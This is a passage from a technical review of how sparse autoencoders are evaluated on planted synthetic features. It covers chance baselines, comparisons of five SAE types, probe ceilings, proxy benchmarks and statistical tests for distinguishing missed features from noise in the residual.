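In very small tests, even a cut-off of 0.8 is too low. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same features, tested recovery with 16 random features in eight dimensions. In eight dimensions, the best of 16 random latents typically has a similarity of about 0.68 with a given feature, and roughly one feature in seven would have a match above 0.8 by chance.

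Scores based on firings have a chance level too. A latent that is always on would get an F1 of 0.57 on the most frequent feature in SynthSAEBench, which fires on 40% of inputs. For scores based on correlated activations, Joshi and colleagues derived a floor of about $\sqrt{2 \ln m / N}$, where $N$ is the number of inputs used for scoring. They advise keeping $N$ at more than ten times $m$. By their formula, though, the floor depends much more on $N$ than on the ratio, and 4,096 latents scored on 8,192 inputs would have a floor of only 0.05. Sparse features are a more serious problem. A feature that fires on 0.05% of 8,192 inputs fires about four times, and a latent that also fires four times would reach a correlation of 0.25 if it fired with the feature just once. The simplest safeguard, which Joshi and colleagues recommend, is to score a random encoder in the same way and report its score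 next to the real encoder's.

### Five types of SAE on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on SynthSAEBench: JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, Matching Pursuit and standard SAEs with an L1 penalty. Each SAE had 4,096 latents. The average number of active latents ranged from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each setting.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best despite their poor reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 and MCC at about 0.78. They did worse at the lowest L0, apparently because many of their latents had almost stopped firing. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor F1 and MCC because they fit superposition noise. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were in between and nearly identical to each other. Matryoshka SAEs mostly kept their lead on F1 and MCC when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, firing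 rates and hierarchy. However, standard L1 SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely, a result the researchers could not explain.

Matching Pursuit SAEs did much better in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the paper that introduced them. On a small hierarchical dataset, they exactly recovered the planted dictionary, as well as which features fired and how strongly. Success on a small planted dataset evidently does not guarantee success on one with 16,384 overlapping features.

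*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ranks Matryoshka SAEs last, and this conflicting result may partly reflect its choice of score. The paper reports a mean best-match similarity of up to 0.825 on SynthSAEBench. An SAE with 4,096 latents could not come close to this figure if the average covered all 16,384 features, since even a dictionary in which every latent merged four features would score only a little over 0.5. The paper must therefore have used wider dictionaries or averaged over latents, and either choice makes its scores hard to compare with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

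### How L0 trades recall for precision

In every type of SAE, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. The reason is mostly arithmetic. On an average input, about 25 of the 4,096 most frequent features are active. If the latents correspond to those features and an SAE activates 15 of them, it catches at most 60% of the firings. If it activates 45, at least 20 must be false alarms, and precision is at most 56%. (These limits apply to all firings pooled together. The benchmark averages over latents, so its figures can differ.)

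False alarms barely affect MCC. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* plots both scores against L0 for the same five types. F1 fell steadily in four of them as L0 rose from 15 to 45, and peaked at an L0 of 25 to 30 in the fifth, Matryoshka SAEs. MCC levelled off or rose gently. Choosing L0 by MCC alone could therefore produce latents that point in good directions but fire far too often.

### The probe as a ceiling

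An F1 of 0.88 could mean that the SAE is flawed, or that superposition noise makes perfect detection impossible. To find out, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. Each probe is a logistic regression classifier that learns from labelled examples when its feature is on. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, with precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968. Most of the gap between 0.88 and 1 therefore comes from the SAE.

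The probe is a natural ceiling because, like a latent in a standard or JumpReLU SAE, it takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. But the probe learns its weights from the true firings, while the SAE has to find the features without labels and also reconstruct the input. Such a latent can't separate "on" from "off" perfectly if no weighted sum can.

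The ceiling does not apply to SAEs that detect features in several steps. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover all the sparse codes that a slower algorithm could from the same compressed data. A reader's comment on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports that the commenter's AI agents added a second step, which switches off any active latent whose removal would do little harm to the reconstruction, and F1 rose to 0.989, above the probes. So 0.974 is roughly the limit for one-step detection, but the activations contain enough information to do better.

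MCC has a separate, lower ceiling. In the same discussion, Chanin describes giving a 4,096-latent decoder the true firings and strengths, so that it only had to learn directions. Its MCC was about 0.87. Claude's improved SAE, which matched the probes on F1, reached 0.84. The limit probably arises because squared error encourages mixing in a narrow dictionary, where the decoder tilts a learned direction towards a missed feature that tends to fire with it. A latent can therefore fire at exactly the right times and still have a skewed direction.

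### Do the usual benchmarks follow true recovery?

On real networks, researchers cannot compute any of these scores. They rely on proxies, many of which are collected in a suite called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, Chanin used planted data to check whether three of them agree with the true scores:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier that may use only $k$ latents to detect a concept.
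- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the $N$ latents that matter most for detecting one class and checks that detectors for related classes still work.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data where two properties always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male. It removes the $N$ latents most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears.

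Chanin built versions of these tests from planted features and ran them on 35 SAEs, covering the five types at seven levels of L0. The table gives the rank correlation between each proxy and the true scores. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the SAEs in the same order. With 35 SAEs, correlations between about −0.33 and 0.33 are hard to distinguish from zero.

| Proxy | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
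|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single feature, $k$ = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combination of features, $k$ = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, $N$ = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N$ = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N$ = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, $N$ = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

All the rows use features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them. Sparse probing did best, but it saturates. On single features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its usual setting of $N$ = 10 was unrelated to MCC. SCR looks acceptable at $N$ = 10, but it ranked an artificial SAE with perfect directions and firings below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a variant of the dataset in which features fire 1.5 times as often, SCR's correlation with MCC fell to −0.10, though that test included only five trained SAEs.

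Sparse probing also fails to detect wrong dictionary vectors, and the correlations do not reveal this. Chanin took an SAE trained on Gemma 2 and shuffled its dictionary vectors, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sparse probing score was 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, because the test uses only the latents' activations. TPP and SCR both dropped to about zero. Sparse probing can therefore show that a latent detects something useful, but not that the SAE has subtracted the right vector from the input to produce the residual.

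Another possible proxy is agreement between SAEs trained from different random starting points. *Position* computed MCC between pairs of such SAEs and found that it rose during training along with the true MCC and ended at a similar value. That test used TopK SAEs with the correct number of latents and the correct L0, both of which are unknown for a real network. SAEs can also agree because they make the same mistake. For example, if "dog" and "barking" nearly always fire together, every SAE might merge them in the same way.

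## The residual when features are missed

Suppose an SAE has learned every feature in a 100-dimensional dataset except one. The missing feature fires on 1% of inputs, always with strength 5, and the experimenter has added random noise with variance 0.01 to every dimension. The residual is pure noise on 99% of inputs, with an average squared length of 100 × 0.01 = 1. It is noise plus a vector of length 5 along the missing feature's direction $y$ on the other 1%, so its average squared length there is 26.

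Averaged over all inputs, the noise contributes 1 to the squared length of the residual and the feature contributes 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The residual is therefore 80% noise. But the noise is spread evenly over 100 dimensions, while the feature's whole contribution lies along one line. The variance of the residual along $y$ is

$$\underbrace{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 5^2}_{\text{feature}} + \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{noise}} \approx 0.25 + 0.01$$

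The feature adds 25 times as much variance along its own direction as the noise does. Given enough inputs, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would return $y$ as its first component.

The residual along $y$ is also asymmetric. It is close to 0 on most inputs and close to 5 on a few, but never close to −5, whereas noise is negative as often as it is positive. Skewness, a standard measure of this asymmetry, is about 9 along $y$ and 0 for normally distributed noise. Since the noise along $y$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1, a simple threshold would show exactly when the missing feature fired.

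Superposition changes this slightly, because latents that belong to other features can pick up part of the missing one. If the closest latent has cosine similarity $c$ with $y$ and fires at strength $5c$, it removes a share $c^2$ of the feature's squared length. The remainder has cosine similarity $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ with $y$. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, $c$ is typically about 0.36, so 87% of the squared length remains and the remainder's cosine similarity with $y$ is 0.93. In SynthSAEBench's 768 dimensions, the change is negligible. A single missed feature is therefore easy to recognise, although the sum of thousands of them can look much like noise.

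### Features that SAEs miss despite having room

An SAE can miss features even when it has a latent for each of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found this with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, about 20 at a time, with strengths mostly near 1, and the SAEs matched this with a target L0 of 20. In one version of the data, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, firing probabilities ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

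With equal firing rates, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while the TopK SAE found 99.9%. With the long-tailed rates, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. The highest explained variance reported for those three is 73%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

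In the long-tailed data, the missed features probably account for very little of the TopK SAE's residual. All features have the same distribution of strengths, so a feature's share of the variance is roughly its share of the firings. The most frequent 43% of features produce almost 99% of all firings. If those are the features TopK recovered, the other 57% supplied only about 1% of the variance, yet the SAE left 29% unexplained. The rest of the residual must then come from features that have a latent, because those latents point in slightly wrong directions, fire at the wrong strength or fail to fire.

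For the other three SAEs, the missed features supplied around 45% of the variance, because the most frequent 8% of features produce only about 55% of the firings. Only 29% of the variance went unexplained, so latents with the wrong directions must have absorbed a good part of what the missed features contributed.

Rare features contribute little to the squared error. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary gradient descent also learns them slowly. They prove that an update rule that corrects for how often each latent is expected to fire learns rare and common features at the same rate near the solution. Their model BeFOND uses this rule and has no encoder. On synthetic data, it detected rare features with few misses or false alarms and needed far fewer training samples than ordinary SAEs. So longer training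 or a better optimiser may be enough to recover some missed features without enlarging the dictionary.

### Why TopK recovered more

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which allows fewer alternative ways to represent the data. The paper repeats the comparison on SynthSAEBench, measuring recovery as the average best-match cosine similarity, and the results are evidence against this explanation.

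| Type of SAE | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK's recovery rose from 0.644 to 0.825 when it was allowed 100 active latents instead of 20, so a strict limit doesn't seem to be what made it work. TopK also reconstructed the data better than the others at both settings. A BatchTopK SAE with the TopK SAE's dictionary should reconstruct about as well as the TopK SAE, since it can distribute the same number of active latents more flexibly. So the BatchTopK SAE's training seems to have got stuck at a poor representation rather than found a good alternative.

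The paper also suggests TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma 2 a trained TopK SAE scored little better than SAEs with parts frozen at random values. But the advantage reappeared on SynthSAEBench, which has correlations and hierarchy. The Gemma 2 scores also do not measure recovery of true features.

The 100-dimensional test is also unusually hard. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, says that identifying $k$ active features out of $n$ takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k \ln(n/k)$. Here that expression is

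$$20 \ln\left(\frac{3200}{20}\right) \approx 101$$

which is almost exactly the number of dimensions available. The theory leaves the constant of proportionality open, but Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, measured it on planted data and found that recovery began to succeed at a constant of about 2. By that standard the test needed about 200 dimensions and had half as many, so even a decoder that knew all 3,200 directions would often fail to tell which 20 were active. SynthSAEBench, with 34 active features out of 16,384, needs about 420 dimensions and has 768.

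In so few dimensions, a wrong dictionary can also reconstruct the data well. If we have 3,200 random latents and add them one at a time, always choosing the one that best fits what is left, the first removes about 13% of the squared length and later ones somewhat less. If each removes a tenth on average, 20 latents leave $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. So an explained variance of 0.67 is no evidence that the dictionary has found the features.

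Still, the TopK SAE recovered nearly every direction when the firing rates were equal. Learning a direction is easier than reading a single input, because the interference from other features averages out over the many inputs on which the feature fires. The other three SAEs therefore missed directions that could be learned, but on data where a wrong dictionary increases reconstruction error only slightly.

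### Absent or merely undetected

A feature that has its own dictionary vector can still end up in the residual if the encoder fails to activate its latent. On those inputs, the residual looks the same as if the dictionary lacked the feature. It points along a fixed direction, has one sign and appears only when the feature fires. The remedy is different, though, because a larger dictionary would only add a duplicate vector.

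The quickest check is to compare the direction in the residual with the existing dictionary vectors. If one of them points the same way, the dictionary already contains the feature. The sign matters because a score that ignores it can credit one latent with two features that point in opposite directions, although a latent that only takes positive values cannot represent both. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents that match a planted direction but have no causal effect, and traces one type to such pairs.

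A more thorough test keeps the dictionary and replaces the encoder with an optimiser. For each input, the optimiser looks for non-negative activations $f$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}} f \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favours sparse solutions. A simple algorithm starts from $f = 0$ and repeats the step

$$f \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; f + \eta\, W_{\text{dec}}^\top (x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}} f) - \eta\lambda\right)$$

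with a small step size $\eta$. Each step compares the current residual with every dictionary vector, raises the activations of latents that would reduce it, and lowers all activations slightly so that weak ones return to zero. FISTA, the version that most researchers use, adds momentum to converge faster. Unlike a standard encoder, the algorithm can correct itself. If one latent already accounts for part of the input, an overlapping latent no longer gets credit for the same part.

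The drop in squared error after the swap is the encoder's share of the residual. The experimenter should choose $\lambda$ to give the same L0 as the original encoder, because extra latents would reduce the error on their own. The penalty also shrinks the activations, so the experimenter should refit the strengths of the chosen latents by least squares. But a flexible encoder can shrink the residual by firing the wrong latents, as Matching Pursuit SAEs show. With planted data, the experimenter can check whether the latents now fire on more of the right inputs.

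### Why a single step loses information

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt) gives a short proof that a one-step encoder cannot recover every sparse combination of features. "Amortisation" means learning one quick rule for all inputs instead of solving each input separately, and the amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by doing this.

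The proof begins by supposing that a perfect encoder exists. When only "dog" fires, the value that the "dog" latent computes before the nonlinearity must equal the strength of "dog", and every other latent's value must be zero or negative. The same holds for "Paris". Now let both fire. The values before the nonlinearity are linear in the input, so they add up. The "dog" latent's value is the strength of "dog" plus whatever "Paris" contributes. But it must still equal the strength of "dog", so the contribution from "Paris" is exactly zero. Repeating this for every pair shows that each feature affects only its own latent:

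$$W_{\text{enc}} Y = I_n$$

where the columns of $Y$ are the $n$ planted directions and $I_n$ is the identity matrix. The identity matrix has rank $n$. The left side passes through only $d$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$, which is smaller than $n$ under superposition. No such encoder can exist.

This is a worst-case result about exact strengths, so it does not show that the errors are large on typical inputs. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that one-step encoders usually succeed on random sparse inputs if they start close to the true dictionary. Detecting whether a feature is on is also easier than measuring its strength, and the one-step probes on SynthSAEBench detected this almost perfectly.

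Vafaii and colleagues prove a related limit on detection. When features are either on or off and Gaussian noise is added, no one-step encoder can compute the true probability that a feature is on if its direction partly overlaps another's. For example, if "dog" and "wolf" overlap, an input that points somewhat along "dog" might contain either, so clear evidence for "wolf" should make "dog" less likely. A latent that computes only one weighted sum of the input cannot fully account for that evidence.

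### When SAEs can recover features at all

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed an idealised SAE with no bias, an encoder that is the transpose of its decoder, and at least as many latents as there are features. They assume that overlapping features form regular polygons or pairs of opposite directions. They prove that the true feature directions then minimise the reconstruction error. The latents may still give the wrong strengths, or not fire at all.

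One of their examples has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder computes 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so after the nonlinearity only the first latent is active, at 0.3. The other two features are missed, and a quarter of the input's squared length remains in the residual.

An optimiser using the same dictionary can reconstruct the input exactly with strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the entire residual came from the encoder. However, the optimiser still misses the third feature and gets the other two strengths wrong. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the input unchanged, and no method could tell from this input alone which strengths were used. A feature can therefore be missed without leaving anything in the residual.

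The example is a hard case because all the features fire at once. Cui and colleagues also prove that as the features become extremely sparse, the SAE recovers them exactly, because overlapping features almost never fire together. The proof assumes only that no two directions have a positive cosine similarity. In a simulation with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the average number of planted features activating the same latent clearly fell as the features became sparser.

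These results do not directly apply to SynthSAEBench, whose random directions overlap positively as often as negatively, or to SAEs with a bias or threshold that can block weak interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends checking recovery guarantees separately for each feature distribution and inference method.

### What happened when researchers replaced the encoder

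O'Neill and colleagues tested replacements for the SAE's encoder on 16 planted features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. With the true dictionary fixed, an encoder with an extra layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one on the correlation version of MCC. An optimiser that started from the SAE's activations scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the optimiser's advantage over the SAE's encoder disappeared. Only sparse coding, which also optimises the activations during training, stayed more than 10% ahead of the SAE.

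There are two reasons not to rely on the exact size of these gaps. First, this test used only eight dimensions, when the measured threshold called for about ten. Second, the planted strengths come from a standard normal distribution, so half are negative. The optimiser as written can output negative values but a standard encoder cannot, which may exaggerate the optimiser's lead. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between the two encoders. The encoder with the extra layer also kept its lead in a run above the threshold, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where the researchers trained both encoders directly on the true strengths.

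Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested up to 10,000 planted features. FISTA with the true dictionary achieved an MCC of at least 0.95 at every size when the test data resembled the training data. With dictionaries learned by SAEs, FISTA did not meaningfully improve on the SAEs' own encoders, because many dictionary vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. They concluded that dictionary learning is the bottleneck.

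In both experiments, a better encoder helps a lot with the right dictionary and very little with a wrong one. But the encoder may be what made the dictionary wrong, since the latents' activations determine how training updates the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore uses FISTA in place of the encoder throughout training. Vafaii and colleagues also report that BeFOND, which refines its activations over several steps, learned more accurate dictionaries than SAEs on synthetic data, and that its advantage grew with superposition.

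But better inference during training is not always enough to recover the features. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained dictionaries with FISTA, they reached an MCC of about 0.98 with 100 features and 1,000 training samples. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and recovery was about as poor as with the SAEs. Replacing the encoder after training is therefore a good way to test whether the current dictionary could give better results, but it doesn't show how the dictionary came to be wrong.

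### Training a second dictionary on the residual

If the missed features are absent from the dictionary, another SAE should be able to learn them from the residual. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a sequence of SAEs, each on the residual left by the previous ones. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) uses the same idea to add features for a specialised subject to an existing SAE. The existing SAE stays frozen, a second one learns to predict its errors on text from the new subject, and the final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE has no constant vector in its decoder, so it adds to the reconstruction only when one of its latents fires.

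With planted data, the experimenter can check what the second dictionary has learned:

1. Freeze the original SAE, list the planted features it missed, and compute its residual on new inputs.
2. Train a second SAE on those residuals.
3. Pair its dictionary vectors one-to-one with the missed features, and count the pairs whose cosine similarity is well above chance. Divide by the total number of missed features, so that any still unfound lower the score.
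4. Compare the remaining vectors with the features that the original SAE had already learned. A close match is a duplicate, which means that the original SAE often failed to detect the feature or got its strength wrong.

In the example with one missing feature, a perfect second dictionary needs only one latent. It would remove 0.25 of the average squared length of 1.25, or 20% of the residual, and leave just the noise. But a smaller residual doesn't prove that the second SAE found a missed feature. A TopK SAE with 1,000 random latents, one active per input, would remove about 10% of pure noise, because the best of 1,000 random directions fits each input fairly well. TopK is also a poor choice here because it makes a latent fire on every input, while the missing feature fires on only 1% of them. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs can leave an input with no active latents.

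Duplicates are especially likely if the original SAE used an L1 penalty. Suppose this SAE underestimates every strength by 0.5. For a feature that fires on 40% of inputs, this leaves a variance of 0.06 in the residual, compared with 0.008 for the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. The second SAE would then reduce its error far more by learning the common feature again than by learning the rare one. Refitting the strengths of the original SAE's active latents by least squares before computing the residual removes most of this error.

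The second dictionary also needs to be large enough. If the original SAE learned only 4,096 of SynthSAEBench's features, a second SAE of the same size could recover at most a third of the missing ones. Training would also push it, like the original, to mix several features into one latent. A low score in the third step therefore does not rule out missed features in the residual unless the second dictionary was large enough to learn them.

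## The residual when only noise is left

A null dataset has no features to find, but an SAE trained on it will still reconstruct part of the data. Suppose the data are Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions and the dictionary consists of 32,768 random vectors. For each input, the encoder activates the 32 vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. The similarity of a random vector with the input has a standard deviation of 0.036, and the top thousandth of a normal distribution averages 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen vectors therefore have an average similarity $a$ of about 0.12. Apart from that they point in unrelated directions, which partly cancel in the sum. If all $k$ active latents get the same well-chosen activation, the SAE explains

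$$R^2 \approx \frac{k a^2}{1 + (k-1)\,a^2} = \frac{32 \times 0.0148}{1 + 31 \times 0.0148} \approx 0.32$$

of the variance. So it takes neither training nor features to explain a third of it. The figure would be the same for real activations, because a random vector has the same distribution of cosine similarities with every input, whether or not that input is noise.

The noisy test set contains features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. If an SAE's latents match the planted directions and the right ones are active, the residual should contain only noise. The SAE also absorbs a little of the noise, because noise along an active latent's direction is indistinguishable from a small change in that latent's strength. If the SAE fits the strengths of $k$ active latents by least squares, the average squared length of the residual is about $(d-k)\sigma^2$. With 34 active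 features in 768 dimensions, the SAE absorbs about 4% of the noise. A residual well above this value must contain something besides noise, and one well below it means that the SAE is activating latents to fit the noise.

On a real network nobody knows $\sigma$, so researchers have looked for other signs of noise.

### Wider dictionaries

One such sign is how the error changes as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width, with 32 active latents, on 768-dimensional Gaussian data. The error fell in proportion to the number of latents raised to the power −0.04. The exponent was about −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model whose activations also have 768 dimensions. With ten times as many latents, the error falls by 45% on GPT-2 but only 9% on the noise.

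The small improvement on noise does not require any learning, because a larger random dictionary has more vectors that happen to lie close to any given input. In the formula above, going from 32,768 random vectors to eight times as many reduces the unexplained share from 67% to 61%, an exponent of −0.05.

Some of the gap between the exponents of −0.04 for the Gaussian data and −0.26 for GPT-2 could come from uneven variance rather than sparse features. The Gaussian data apparently had equal variance in every direction, whereas a language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If most of the variance lay in 150 dimensions and the dictionary vectors did too, the same calculation would give an exponent of about −0.1 for pure noise. A null dataset with the same covariance as the activations would control for this difference.

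On activations from GPT-4, Gao and colleagues got a much better fit by adding a constant to the power law. Their formula for the unexplained share, given $n$ latents of which $k$ are active, is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The second term does not depend on $n$ and equals 0.20 for 32 active latents. The first term is about 0.10 for an SAE with 16 million latents. By this formula, two thirds of what such an SAE leaves unexplained would remain no matter how wide it became.

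The 0.20 is not simply the amount of noise in GPT-4's activations. It can't be a true limit, since an infinitely wide SAE can reconstruct anything. Gao and colleagues say they do not fully understand the term. They hypothesize that activations are made up of components with different amounts of structure, and that the error falls more slowly on the less structured ones. An error term with an exponent of −0.04 would shrink by only a quarter as the dictionary grew a thousandfold, so it could easily look constant in a fit.

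A flat curve shows that extra latents are not helping, at this L0 and with this training method. Planted data without any noise can produce one in at least two ways:

- The L0 may be too low. If each input has 34 active features and the SAE may activate only 15 latents, a dictionary with one clean latent per feature leaves at least 19 features in the residual. Making it wider does not change this.
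- There may be far more features than latents. Suppose a million features are equally common and each latent learns one. Going from 1,000 latents to 10,000 reduces the unexplained share from 99.9% to 99%. The curve is flatter than the one for Gaussian noise until the dictionary has about 40,000 latents, and after that it gets steadily steeper.

Poor training can also flatten the curve, for instance if the added latents never fire. A steep curve doesn't prove that the SAE is finding separate features, because adding latents also reduces the error on curved features.

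### The spectrum of pure noise

Another common test looks at how the variance of the residual is distributed over directions. Principal component analysis computes the covariance matrix of the residual and finds its eigenvalues, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. If the residual is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, all the true eigenvalues equal $\sigma^2$. The measured ones differ because the number of inputs $N$ is finite. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, they fill a band with the edges

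$$\lambda_{\pm} = \sigma^2 \left(1 \pm \sqrt{d/N}\right)^2$$

For noise of variance 1 in 100 dimensions, measured on 10,000 inputs, $\sqrt{d/N}$ is 0.1 and the band runs from 0.81 to 1.21. An eigenvalue of 1.15 could therefore be noise, but one of 1.5 almost certainly isn't. With a million inputs, the band narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02.

A missed feature adds variance along its direction, and it produces an eigenvalue above the band only if it adds more than $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/N}$. With noise of variance 1, a feature of strength 5 has to fire on more than 0.4% of inputs when there are 10,000 inputs, and on more than 0.04% when there are a million. The lone missed feature in the previous section added 25 times as much variance as the noise along its direction, so its eigenvalue would be far above the band.

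*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. It uses the Marchenko–Pastur band as a reference for noise-like activations and interprets eigenvalues outside that band as structured directions that matter for the task. This is sound when a few strong directions are embedded in noise, which statisticians call the spiked covariance model. Superposition differs because there may be many more features than directions.

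### A thousand missed features that look like noise

Suppose the SAE has missed 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. Their directions are random, and each fires independently on 1% of inputs with strength 5. There is no added noise at all. The residual on a typical input is the sum of ten feature vectors, and its variance, averaged over directions, is

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 5^2}{100} \approx 2.48$$

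The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix run from about 1.16 to 4.29, and none of them stands apart from the rest. These are again the edges of a Marchenko–Pastur band, but with the 1,000 features in place of the $N$ inputs:

$$2.48 \left(1 \pm \sqrt{100/1000}\right)^2$$

The Marchenko–Pastur law applies to any large collection of random vectors, including the feature directions here. The spectrum therefore matches that of pure noise measured on only 1,000 inputs. A researcher who fits a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the eigenvalues with its width left free will get an excellent fit and may conclude that the residual is noise.

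Setting the width of the noise band from the actual number of inputs helps only a little. With a million inputs, the band would run only from 2.43 to 2.52, and nearly half of the residual's 100 eigenvalues lie above it, so the residual clearly does not have equal variance in every direction. But the corresponding directions are blends of many features, and no set of 100 perpendicular directions could list 1,000 features. Noise in a real network could well be stronger in some directions than in others, too. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as this residual has the same spectrum, so no test based on variance can tell the two apart.

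Even the unevenness disappears if the feature directions are spread out as well as possible. SynthSAEBench nudges its directions apart by reducing the sum of their squared cosine similarities. Apart from a constant, this sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $YY^\top$, where the columns of $Y$ are the feature directions. The eigenvalues themselves always add up to the number of features, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. If the features also have equal variances, the residual then has the same variance in every direction, just like the simplest kind of noise. (The benchmark stops after 100 steps, so it may not get that far.)

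What distinguishes the missed features from noise is the shape of the distribution along each direction. Excess kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur compared with a normal distribution, for which it is zero. A single feature that fires on 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of about 95, because it is nearly always at zero and occasionally far from it. For a sum of independent features, the excess kurtosis along a direction $u$ is

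$$K(u) = 95 \times \frac{\sum_i (y_i \cdot u)^4}{\left(\sum_i (y_i \cdot u)^2\right)^2}$$

Along the direction of a planted feature, that feature contributes 1 to both sums. The other 999 add about 0.29 to the upper sum and 9.99 to the lower one, so

$$K \approx 95 \times \frac{1.29}{10.99^2} \approx 1.0$$

Along a random direction, the same calculation gives $95 \times 0.29 / 10^2 \approx 0.3$. The table also includes skewness.

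| Direction | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed feature's direction | 2.72 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| A random direction | 2.48 | within about 0.04 of zero | 0.3 |
| Any direction, Gaussian noise of equal variance | 2.48 | 0 | 0 |

The residual has only 10% more variance along a missed feature's direction than along a random one, but more than three times the excess kurtosis and clearly positive skewness. Rarer features can be easier to spot this way. If the 12,288 surplus features in SynthSAEBench fired independently and equally often, about nine at a time, the excess kurtosis along each one's direction would be about 5.

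With 10,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, the kurtosis estimated along a known direction is typically within 0.05 of zero. Searching for unknown directions takes many more inputs, because some directions have high kurtosis by chance. Suppose there are $N$ inputs in $d$ dimensions, and a direction points straight at one of them. That input's value along the direction is about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations, which adds roughly $d^2/N$ to the kurtosis. In 100 dimensions with 10,000 inputs, that is about 1, the same as for a real feature. With a million inputs it is 0.01. The number of inputs should therefore be well above $d^2$, and the experimenter should re-measure any promising direction on fresh inputs.

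Training an SAE on the residual is another way to search for such directions, since its reconstruction depends on more than the covariance. In this example, an SAE with 1,000 latents, ten of them active, could in principle reconstruct the residual perfectly. On Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, 1,000 random latents would explain only about 43% of the variance. A fair test is therefore to train the same SAE twice, once on the residual and once on Gaussian noise with the residual's mean and covariance, and measure how much better it reconstructs the residual.

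### Superposition noise is not added noise

Added noise is independent of the features, so it remains in the residual even if the experimenter subtracts every planted feature at its exact strength. Superposition noise would vanish, because it consists only of features. Any error it leaves in the residual comes from latents that fire at the wrong strength or on the wrong inputs.

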